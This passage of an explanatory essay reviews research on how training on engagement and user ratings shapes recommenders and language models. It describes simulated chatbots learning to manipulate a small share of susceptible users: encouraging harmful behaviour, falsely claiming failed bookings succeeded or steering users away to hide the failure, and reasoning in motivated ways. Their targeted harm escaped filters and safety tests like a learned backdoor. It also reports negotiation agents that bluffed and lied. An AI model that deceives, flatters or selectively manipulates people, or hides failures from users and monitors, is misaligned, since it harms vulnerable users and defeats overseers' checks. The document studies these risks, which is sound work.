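AI companies also select among versions. When OpenAI compared candidates for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, employees said that users of the version called HH were more likely to come back daily. A developer could train every candidate on immediate reactions alone and still favour one that changes its users, by releasing the candidate with the best retention. Nobody has shown that this happened with HH, but the incentive to change users can come from release decisions as well as from the training reward.

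In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users who gradually adopted tastes that the recommender seemed likely to serve well. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, and therefore easier to engage. They then compared a recommender trained to do well on the next choice with one trained by reinforcement learning to increase engagement over a whole series of choices.

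The results were judged by valuing the same chosen items according to three sets of tastes: the user's tastes at the time, the user's initial tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
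| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on the first measure, which corresponds to the engagement that companies try to increase. It did so by changing people's tastes to ones that were easy to satisfy. The things people ended up choosing were worthless by the standard of their original tastes.

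The penalised recommender was trained on the sum of all three values. This kept users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. In practice a company cannot observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer them from records of what people saw and chose, and to predict how a new recommender would change them. This model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one's total, at 8.91 instead of 6.33.

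The researchers chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change people, and they caution that real settings may differ. Their penalty can also apply to changes that people have good reason to make. A student who comes to enjoy mathematics, for example, has moved away from both their initial tastes and those that random recommendations would have produced. Krueger and colleagues would rather remove the reward for changing people than reward keeping them the same, because good arguments and evidence should be able to change someone's mind.

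### Learning from behaviour the system has shaped

The loop can cause trouble even if nobody's tastes change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user chose one item, based on its position in the recommended list and an imperfect idea of how much they would enjoy it.

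A pick from the top of the list partly reflects taste and partly position. If the company treats it purely as taste, the recommender will suggest more items like it and collect more picks that seem to confirm the suggestion. To measure the effect, the researchers trained several standard recommenders in two ways, either once or again at every step, and compared both with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

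The measure of similarity between two users was the number of items both had picked divided by the number either had picked. Two people who each picked ten items, five of them the same, score 5/15, or one third. Some similarity is desirable, since people with similar tastes should find some of the same things. After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the excess kept growing without making them any better off.

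Users who benefited least from the recommendations had generally become most like their nearest neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes suffer most, because a recommender that describes everyone with a few numbers captures those tastes poorly. In a preliminary attempt to correct for the recommender's influence, weighting the records differently made users better off and less alike.

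The data can therefore hide a badly served minority even when its members keep using the system. Chaney's users must pick something at every step, so those with unusual tastes settle for what the majority likes, and the records make them look like satisfied members of that majority. If the thirty users who needed step-by-step explanations stayed and put up with terse answers, a developer would be even less likely to notice them than if they had quit.

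### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Experiments on real users have found smaller effects than the simulations might suggest, and sometimes none. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on *affective polarisation*, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for those of another. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded from this and three related papers that changing feed algorithms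 has limited power to depolarise people.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason for the null result. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off.

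Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, participants were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The share of participants following a conservative account rose from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, because about three times as many people took part in that comparison. Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following the accounts they had discovered through the algorithm, and those accounts then filled their chronological feeds. Meta's experiment, which only switched algorithms off, could have missed an earlier effect of the same kind.

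This is field evidence for one part of Chaney's account, since the algorithm influenced people's choices and those choices outlasted it. A company that trained a model on the accounts people follow would be training it partly on the results of its own past recommendations. However, the experiment did not test whether people had become more alike. The effect appeared only among the minority who had been using the chronological feed instead of X's default, and they may differ from other users. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation.

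A more targeted change did influence affective polarization. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to alter the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

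Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in American society. But both intervals come close to zero. The final survey also took place the day after the experiment, so the results do not show how long the feelings lasted. Changes in anger and sadness were significant while people were scrolling but not in the final survey.

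The extension had no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked or reshared posts. This suggests that a company could reduce hostility without losing much engagement. It also means that an A/B test based on those measures would probably not have distinguished a feed that made people feel warmer towards their opponents from one that made them feel colder.

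The results are less contradictory than they look. Replacing an entire feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook it reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the content they expected to matter. As Milli and colleagues point out, an algorithm can also affect people by changing what others choose to post. None of the three experiments could detect a shift like that, which the Polish party described, because each compared people whose feeds drew on the same publishers and politicians.

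The experiments show that feeds can influence people, but none of them tested whether a recommender had learned to do so because it raised its score. The evidence for that still comes only from theory and simulations.

### What carries over to language models

A recommender can select only from what others have made. Facebook's formula made the feed angrier partly because publishers and political parties worked out, over months, what it rewarded and wrote accordingly. A language model writes its own content, so training can make the same adjustment directly. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host serving chips, and remark that the comparison starts to strain when the host can engineer each chip to maximise how many the guest eats. That part of the comparison fits better for a language model that composes every sentence for one reader.

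A feed affects what someone reads, but a language model agent with access to their email and bank card can also take actions that affect which invitations they accept and what they buy. If the agent handled these things to its own advantage, it could make its user easier to satisfy without persuading them of anything.

A language model can also infer from a few sentences whether it is talking to an expert or to someone lonely and suggestible, and answer each differently. Recommenders personalise too, but mostly from a history of clicks. Small average effects are therefore less reassuring for language models, since they could include large effects on a few users. Suppose a model moved one user in a hundred by 20 degrees on Piccardi's thermometer and left everyone else alone. The average would change by 0.2 degrees, far too little for an experiment of that size to detect. Researchers have looked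 for such selective behaviour in chatbots trained to please simulated users.

An assistant's success signals may follow people's goals more closely than clicks do. People usually open a coding tool because they want something built, and a change in the programmer's tastes won't make a failing program pass its tests. Signals like test results therefore leave far less room for the effects that Carroll and colleagues simulated. This protection is weaker for advice, companionship and writing, where the user's opinion is often the only measure of success.

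Even when success is measured accurately, the success rate can rise simply because users change what they ask for. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests to an assistant are easy and succeed 90 per cent of the time, and the other 20 are hard and succeed 30 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is 78 per cent. If users learn to stop bringing the hard requests, the rate rises to 90 per cent, though the assistant has not improved and people get less done. This is auto-induced distributional shift, and it occurs here without false records or manipulated opinions. A developer could detect it by tracking the mix of requests along with the success rate.

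The recommender research also complicates the case for waiting before recording success. Waiting gives problems time to appear, as it did for the customers who learned that their television was not 8K. But in Carroll's simulation, the recommender trained for long-term engagement changed people most, because it had time to benefit from the change. Whether a delay helps therefore depends on what the developer measures. A tenant's beliefs don't change whether the deposit was returned. But if the developer measures whether the tenant is still satisfied or still subscribed, a longer wait gives training more opportunity to reward a model for changing the tenant.

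## How a model learns to single out users who can be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on users' ratings can produce a chatbot that manipulates a few susceptible users and treats everyone else well. The paper calls someone a *gameable user* if harmful means, such as flattery or deception, can lead them to give a good rating. Language models played all the users in the experiments.

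### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. KTO does not need comparisons between two answers, only single answers marked good or bad, which is what a company gets from its thumbs buttons. For an answer y to a prompt x, it measures how much more probable the answer is now than under a reference version of the model:

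r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Training then raises σ(β(r − z)) for an answer marked good and σ(β(z − r)) for one marked bad, which makes good answers more probable and bad ones less probable. Here z estimates how far the whole model has moved from the reference version, β is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because the curve flattens at both ends, KTO has little further effect on an answer whose probability has already changed a lot.

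Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model talked with thousands of simulated users.
2. A second model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. KTO updated the model on these examples, and the next round began with new conversations.

Most experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and no run used the same one twice, so the model could not do well by memorising them. Another copy of the Llama model usually played the users.

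### What the model learned

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user has a problem such as gambling or violence and wants approval to continue | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | The booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
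| Politics | The user's wording reveals a political position | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In the first experiments, every user was gameable. The original model behaved well except for some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In the therapy setting, one simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery habit who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. In the advice setting, the model reassured a transplant patient who wanted to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection.

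Some of these lessons carried over to other settings. A model trained only on advice also learned to lie about bookings, and its average rating in that setting rose from 2.9 to 7.7 out of 10, compared with 8.3 for a model trained on bookings. But training on bookings did not raise ratings in the therapy setting.

### Two per cent is enough

Williams and colleagues consider it unrealistic for all users of a therapy chatbot to be gameable, since many people who ask for help want to hear difficult truths. They therefore mixed gameable users, who gave high ratings when the model approved of their harmful behaviour, with users who gave high ratings when it helped them stop. The model also received notes about each user, as a chatbot with a memory would. The notes described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot's advice and the others as independent.

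When only 2 per cent of users could be manipulated, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the other 98 per cent appropriately, as the average ratings for the two groups show.

| Training | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| All users gameable | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 2% of users gameable | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The model trained only on users who could be manipulated became terrible for everyone else, which any test on ordinary users would have revealed. The model trained on a mix of manipulable and ordinary users got better ratings from both groups.

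The researchers then gave this model two nearly identical cases. In each, a restaurant owner had shouted at a cook and snapped at his wife, and wanted to control his anger. The model helped him look for its causes when the notes described him as receptive to feedback, but told him to yell more often when the notes described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible.

### Why the majority does not protect the minority

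Suppose gameable users score manipulation 0.9 and honesty 0.3, while everyone else scores manipulation 0.2 and honesty 0.8.

| Behaviour | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Manipulates only gameable users | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

If the model has to treat all users alike, honesty scores much higher than manipulation. Once it can tell the groups apart, the highest-scoring policy is to manipulate only the 2 per cent who can be manipulated. The majority's ratings cannot prevent this, because they lower the score for manipulation only in conversations with the majority. The pooled objective rises by just 0.012, which an A/B test of average ratings would show as a small improvement.

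The majority does offer some protection when the model is unsure who it is talking to. If p is the probability that a user is gameable, the expected scores are

manipulation: 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

honesty: 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p)

With these numbers, manipulating the users who show a cue scores higher than honesty only if more than half of them are gameable. Among 1,000 users, 20 are gameable. Suppose 18 of them write in a certain way, as do 1 per cent of the other 980. About 28 people then show the cue, and 65 per cent of them are gameable, so manipulating all 28 scores higher than honesty. If 5 per cent of the others wrote that way, only 27 per cent of those showing the cue would be gameable, and honesty would score higher. A small minority is therefore at risk only if the cue is quite reliable, and some people outside the minority will be manipulated by mistake.

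The researchers tested how obvious the cue had to be. In one version, the notes gave only each user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may at first have made the model more careful. In another version, there were no notes, and the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but did better after a second.

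In the final test, both groups of users had identical opening messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was gameable. The model behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. Half the users in all these tests were gameable, so the tests show that a model can learn from weak cues, but not that weak cues are enough when only 2 per cent of users are gameable.

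The blog post for the paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* argues that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share of the data. A language model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training data is about Paris. In a pool of a million rated conversations, 2 per cent is 20,000 examples and 0.1 per cent is 1,000. A larger pool could therefore make it easier for a model to learn to target a rare group.

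Training on paid raters' judgments carries less of this risk. Raters can also be fooled, but the model usually has no information about the person who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. When users give the score, the model has access to their messages and stored notes, which contain much more information about them.

### Safety data and filters

The researchers first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into the training data to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. This slightly reduced harm in some settings but had little effect overall, even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the data.

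They then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a harm scale with a strict cut-off, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the harm scale with negative examples did not give the sum of their separate benefits.

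In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully. The blog post attributes this to extrapolation from the mild conversations that passed the filter. Users gave higher ratings to the slightly more approving ones, and training pushed the model further in that direction until it behaved worse than any example it had learned from. By the end, the judge was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. If this explanation is right, a developer would need to check whether the remaining examples consistently reward slightly worse answers, even after removing every harmful one.

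The filter failed differently in the booking setting. It stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model began talking people out of booking instead. When a user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and the tool failed, the model remarked that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first. The judge let many such replies through, even though it could see the error and the researchers had told it that hiding errors was deceptive. The filter backfired, because customers eventually discover a false booking but may never suspect that friendly advice was hiding an error.

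In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compared filtering out manipulation to whack-a-mole. Each filter removes one form, but the ratings still reward manipulation, so a subtler form can replace it. A listener asked whether a developer could train a model to identify gameable users and exclude them from training. Carroll thought the model's own reasoning might help identify them but had no worked-out answer.

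Excluding users who can be manipulated from training would remove the reward for targeting them, provided the developer found nearly all of them. But they would also lose their influence over the shared model, including on ordinary tasks where their feedback is sound. Exclusion would not help with bookings, because no user can see the failed tool call and so every user can be manipulated.

### Why standard tests missed it

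Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, all scored so that higher is worse. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion shifts the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures how much a user's remarks about a piece of work change the model's feedback on it.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
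|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Advice, all users gameable | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that targeted 2 per cent of users looked slightly safer than the original in tests. The test prompts did not contain the notes that triggered the harmful behaviour, so the model answered as it would answer users it did not target. The safety data barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the test scores further, so a developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that it had worked.

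The researchers compare this to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but this one came from ordinary training on ratings and was triggered by a type of person.

A reader of the blog post suggested rerunning the safety tests with each user's stored memory included. One of the researchers replied that this would probably detect some but not all of the harmful behaviour. Very long conversations would also cost more to test, and a judge would still miss subtle steering, as it did with bookings. Only the developer, not outside evaluators, can check the model on the kinds of conversation it was trained on.

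### How the written reasoning came to justify the harm

The team also asked a therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying. The model had been trained without written reasoning, on a population in which 10 per cent of users were gameable. In nearly every harmful case, the reasoning presented the advice as good for the user. For a user recovering from methamphetamine addiction, the justification was that the drug would protect his job and that a therapist had a duty to make him feel hopeful. When the notes described the same man as open to other ways of managing stress, the reasoning set out a plan to help him avoid a relapse.

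The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. In an extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that the drug would kill the user. The model recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. Its reasoning in one attempt included "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Openly exploitative reasoning was rare, so a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would miss most cases.

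This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the replies. The prompt included repeated, pressing requests for the model to explain its motives, because its reasoning was otherwise shallow, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But the pattern also appears elsewhere. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that motivated reasoning can emerge from standard reinforcement learning that puts no pressure on the written reasoning, when later instructions conflict with what training rewarded.

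### Larger models and another training method

Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later studied 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings to make half the users in each gameable, and measured how much more harmfully a model treated those users than the rest.

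Selective harm decreased with model size in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) but increased with it in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. The therapy prompt gave the model the role of a therapist and explicitly described certain users as vulnerable. In the advice setting, the model was a general assistant and had to infer from a user's style whether they wanted validation.

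To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to eliminate the link between larger size and greater harm, but the results came close to those for therapy only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs of vulnerability. The second finding is more worrying for general assistants, because they are rarely told that a user is easily led.

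Safety training accounted for the protection in the therapy setting. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without it exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. But the protection was hard to predict. Three of the Qwen models showed no selective harm at the start, yet the one with 4 billion parameters ended up worse than the two smallest. Of seven existing safety tests, only a sycophancy test strongly predicted selective harm, and only in the advice setting.

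The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and so mostly reinforces answers the model already tends to give. The KTO experiments picked the highest-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if its user rated it highly. A company that trains on occasional thumbs up from millions of conversations may be closer to the KTO setup.

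Neither study included a model as large as today's leading ones. The therapy result suggests that manipulation doesn't always increase with model size, but the advice and politics results give no reason to expect larger models to be safe.

### How realistic the experiments are

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. Their booking tool failed every time, which real ones do not. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful step always enjoyed it at first, which made them rate the chatbot highly. The researchers say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does.

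They also argue that the simulated users need to resemble only a small minority of real people, since the model learned to target gameable users even when they were 2 per cent of the total. This is a good answer to the objection that most people would never reward such advice. But real gameable users may be less consistent than the simulated ones, who rewarded approval of their harmful plans every time. A real person might welcome encouragement one evening and resent it the next. Real users may also be harder for a model to identify, since the simulated users' notes often made it nearly explicit that they would reward approval.

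An experiment with real users would be expensive, and exposing vulnerable people to such a chatbot could be unethical. The researchers point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human raters' judgments taught models to persuade people that wrong answers were right. They also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to train on user feedback. These cases suggest a link but do not show that the training caused the harm. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is better evidence that users' ratings can make a deployed chatbot more flattering, but does not show that the model singled out susceptible people. So far, researchers have demonstrated learned targeting only in simulation.

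### Whether measuring later success would help

Recording success later would remove part of the incentive to manipulate, because some users would have learned the outcome by then. A couple who arrive at a restaurant and find no table, for example, will not count the booking as a success. Suppose that gameable users who learn the outcome score the chatbot as the majority does, giving 0.2 for manipulation and 0.8 for honesty. If a fraction d of gameable users learn it, manipulation scores 0.9 − 0.7d on average and honesty scores 0.3 + 0.5d. Honesty scores higher once more than half have learned the outcome.

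The person talked out of the film festival may never learn that the tool failed, just as the simulated dishwasher customer never learned of the cheaper machine. Liang and colleagues describe a version of hindsight simulation, called *oracle hindsight*, that supplies full information about the outcome. It could reveal the failed tool call, but real users cannot report a failure they don't know about.

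Measuring later also fails when the user's goal is the problem. One simulated user in the therapy setting wanted to buy a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent, after promising her partner to spend less. The trained model told her she absolutely needed it. If the developer waits to see whether she bought the bag and still likes it, the answer may well be yes. Asking a year later whether she is in debt would be more informative, but it would no longer measure whether she got what she wanted.

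## Negotiation, sales and pricing: when one side's success is another's loss

The handbag buyer would mostly harm herself, but in a bargain one side's success is partly the other's loss, even if both are honest and know what they want.

Suppose the seller of a used fridge will accept anything above $60, and the buyer will pay anything up to $100. Economists call these limits *reservation prices*. If the two agree on a price p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p. These gains add up to a *surplus* of $40 at any price between the limits, so the price only determines how they divide it. If the talks fail, neither gains anything.

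### Three ways to reward a deal

If only sellers are in the pool and the developer records how much each one gains, the pooled objective rises with the price. Moving from $80 to $90 raises the seller's gain from $20 to $30, so training favours the higher price unless it drives away more than a third of buyers. The records leave out the buyer's $10 loss. The reward also doesn't depend on how the agent got the $90, so the agent receives the same reward for mentioning the fridge's new compressor as for inventing a rival offer of $89, if they have the same effect.

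If success were recorded more crudely, for example by whether the sale went through, a seller's agent could improve its record by dropping the price to $61 or by making false claims to persuade hesitant buyers to sign.

If both sides use the same model, the developer receives two records of one deal. The simplest training procedure rewards each side's messages according to that side's own gain. Suppose each agent can either bargain moderately or press hard. Two moderate agents settle at $80. If only one presses, it moves the price by $10 in its favour. If both press, they reach a deal only 60 per cent of the time, still at $80.

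| | Buyer's agent is moderate | Buyer's agent presses hard |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent is moderate | Seller $20, buyer $20 | Seller $10, buyer $30 |
| Seller's agent presses hard | Seller $30, buyer $10 | Seller $12, buyer $12 |

Each agent earns more by pressing hard, whatever the other does, so both learn to do it. Together they then earn an average of $24 instead of $40.

The developer could instead reward both sides with the sum of their gains:

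(p − 60) + (100 − p) = 40

The price drops out of the total, so the agents can raise the total only by closing more worthwhile deals and have no reason to bluff. But a buyer may not want an agent that is indifferent between paying $65 and paying $95. The price also affects the total again if one side is given more weight. If sellers count double, the total becomes p − 20, where p is the price, and it rises with every dollar the buyer pays.

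The two methods seem to serve the same pooled objective, since the average of two gains is just half their sum. The difference is in how the update assigns credit. Let R_S and R_B be the seller's and buyer's gains, and let g_S and g_B be the changes to the weights that would make each side's messages more likely. The updates are

own gain: E[R_S g_S + R_B g_B]

sum of gains: E[(R_S + R_B)(g_S + g_B)]

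Multiplying out the second expression gives a term that the first lacks, R_B g_S, which accounts for how the seller's messages affected the buyer. A developer that does not know two of its users are bargaining with each other can only use the first expression.

Even the sum of the buyer's and seller's gains leaves out third parties. Suppose the $40 is what remains after the seller pays $15 to dispose of the buyer's old fridge legally. If the seller dumps it outside a neighbour's house instead, the recorded gains rise to $55, but the neighbour pays $30 to have it removed, so the three people together are $15 worse off.

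### An early negotiator that learned to bluff

Researchers saw trained negotiation models bluff long before the current generation of chatbots. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, then at Facebook, collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of people divided up books, hats and balls. Each person had a private value for every item, and the whole collection was worth 10 points to each of them. The researchers first trained a small model to imitate these conversations, then used reinforcement learning to raise its own score in talks with a fixed copy of the imitator.

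The imitator had compromised too readily. The agents trained or set to pursue their own score sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could "concede" it later, though nobody had designed them to deceive. Lewis and colleagues note that people in the original data were generally honest, so an agent that only imitated them would rarely deceive, but a deceptive remark could still earn a high score.

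The researchers also tested the agents on people, who thought they were talking to other people. One version planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible reply. In the table, a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Talks ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
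| Reinforcement learning and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning had raised the agent's score against the imitator from 5.4 to 7.1. But when the agent bargained harder with people, they more often refused to agree, which left them worse off and the agent no better off.

### Training on one side's profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether training language models for profit makes them less honest. In each round of a simulated market, a buyer and a seller each send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The goods are everyday items such as rice and soap, and a deal that benefits both sides is always possible. The researchers varied whether each agent knew the other's price limit exactly or only the range it came from. GPT-5.2 rated honesty from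 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against the agent's own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying.

The team first tried five models without extra training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When one agent knew more than the other, the informed agent scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, so it usually misled the other side to some degree. Even so, the uninformed agent got more than half the surplus, partly because it opened with demands beyond the other's true limit about two thirds of the time. The informed agent knew that a deal was possible and gave way.

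Training made the models better at bargaining. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and its variant CISPO. The reward was the trained side's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The other side kept its original weights and did not know the trained side's limit. The third column scales the price changes to the fridge sale's $40 surplus.

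| Trained side and method | Price change (share of surplus) | On a $40 surplus | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | $18 lower | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | $18 lower | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | $14 higher | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | $19 higher | −0.72 |

With CISPO, the trained seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, equivalent to $101 for the fridge. The buyer had been getting 63 per cent of the surplus and now made a small average loss. A buyer that kept to its limit would have avoided the loss, so the result partly reflects how weak the untrained model was. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, by 28 percentage points with the CISPO seller and 13 points with the GRPO seller.

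Honesty fell even though the training did not reward lying and slightly penalised straying from the original model. But lying was not always the cause of the price changes. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, the trained buyer's advantage almost vanished, which suggests that the buyer had relied on persuasion. The trained seller still got higher prices but closed only 2.5 per cent of deals, down from 63 per cent. It had relied mainly on aggressive offers and seems to have needed the messages to keep buyers from leaving.

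Another experiment closely matches the case in which both sides are in the pool and each is credited with its own gain. A model played both buyer and seller using one shared set of added weights, and training rewarded it according to the role it was playing. It learned to push the price in its favour in both roles, but the effect was two to three times larger when it was the seller. When neither side knew the other's limit, the price moved towards the seller by 15 to 23 per cent of the surplus. The model also became less honest as a seller and more trusting as a buyer.

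Equal treatment in training therefore did not produce an equal split. It also reduced the total surplus that the two sides realised. In one condition with CISPO, sellers gained 15 per cent of the available surplus and buyers lost 22 per cent, so their combined share fell from 90 to 83 per cent. The paper's main text gives a maximum loss of 14 per cent for self-play, but its appendix gives 8 per cent and attributes the 14 per cent figure to the shared model selling to an untrained buyer.

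At three higher price levels, up to $10,000, price and honesty each changed in the same direction as at the original level, and a second judge also found that honesty fell. But all the training used one small model with its written reasoning switched off. The agents never met twice, so a reputation for lying could not hurt them.

### A buyer trained on verifiable rewards

A larger model learned to bargain much more effectively. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products listed on Amazon. Another copy of the model acted as the seller, and the software stopped it from selling below cost. The reward for a purchase was

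R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the price. Failing to agree earned 0, and offering more than the budget earned −1. The developer can calculate this reward exactly, so the false satisfaction that spoils thumbs ratings cannot affect it.

The agent first learned to make low opening offers, then made them so low that sellers walked away. After about 20 updates, it raised its offers and began closing deals again. After about 30 updates, it lowered them again, but this time it kept sellers talking and still closed about 90 per cent of deals.

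On new products, the trained buyer got 84 per cent of the surplus in the deals it closed, compared with 24 per cent before training and 44 per cent for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning. In the fridge sale, the trained buyer would pay about $66 at that share, compared with $90 before training and $82 for GPT-5.4. It also did better than the other buyers when GPT-5.4 was the seller, although it had not trained against GPT-5.4. Its average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer, though it closed 75 per cent of deals and GPT-5.4 closed 91 per cent.

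Liu and colleagues did not measure honesty, but one of their transcripts shows a trained buyer misstating its limit. With a budget of $56 for a beauty product, the untrained buyer offered the whole amount on its second turn. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved up to $30 and told the seller "I can go no higher." This was false, though it is a familiar kind of bluff that many people would accept from someone bargaining for them. Training that rewards the buyer's savings does not discourage such bluffs, even if the savings are recorded with perfect accuracy.

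The researchers also gave the seller a persona that begged desperately for a higher price. The trained buyer took 70 per cent of the surplus, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-5.4. The researchers count this as resistance to emotional manipulation, which is reasonable if the desperation is fake, but the reward would be the same if it were real.

### Worse deals that nobody noticed

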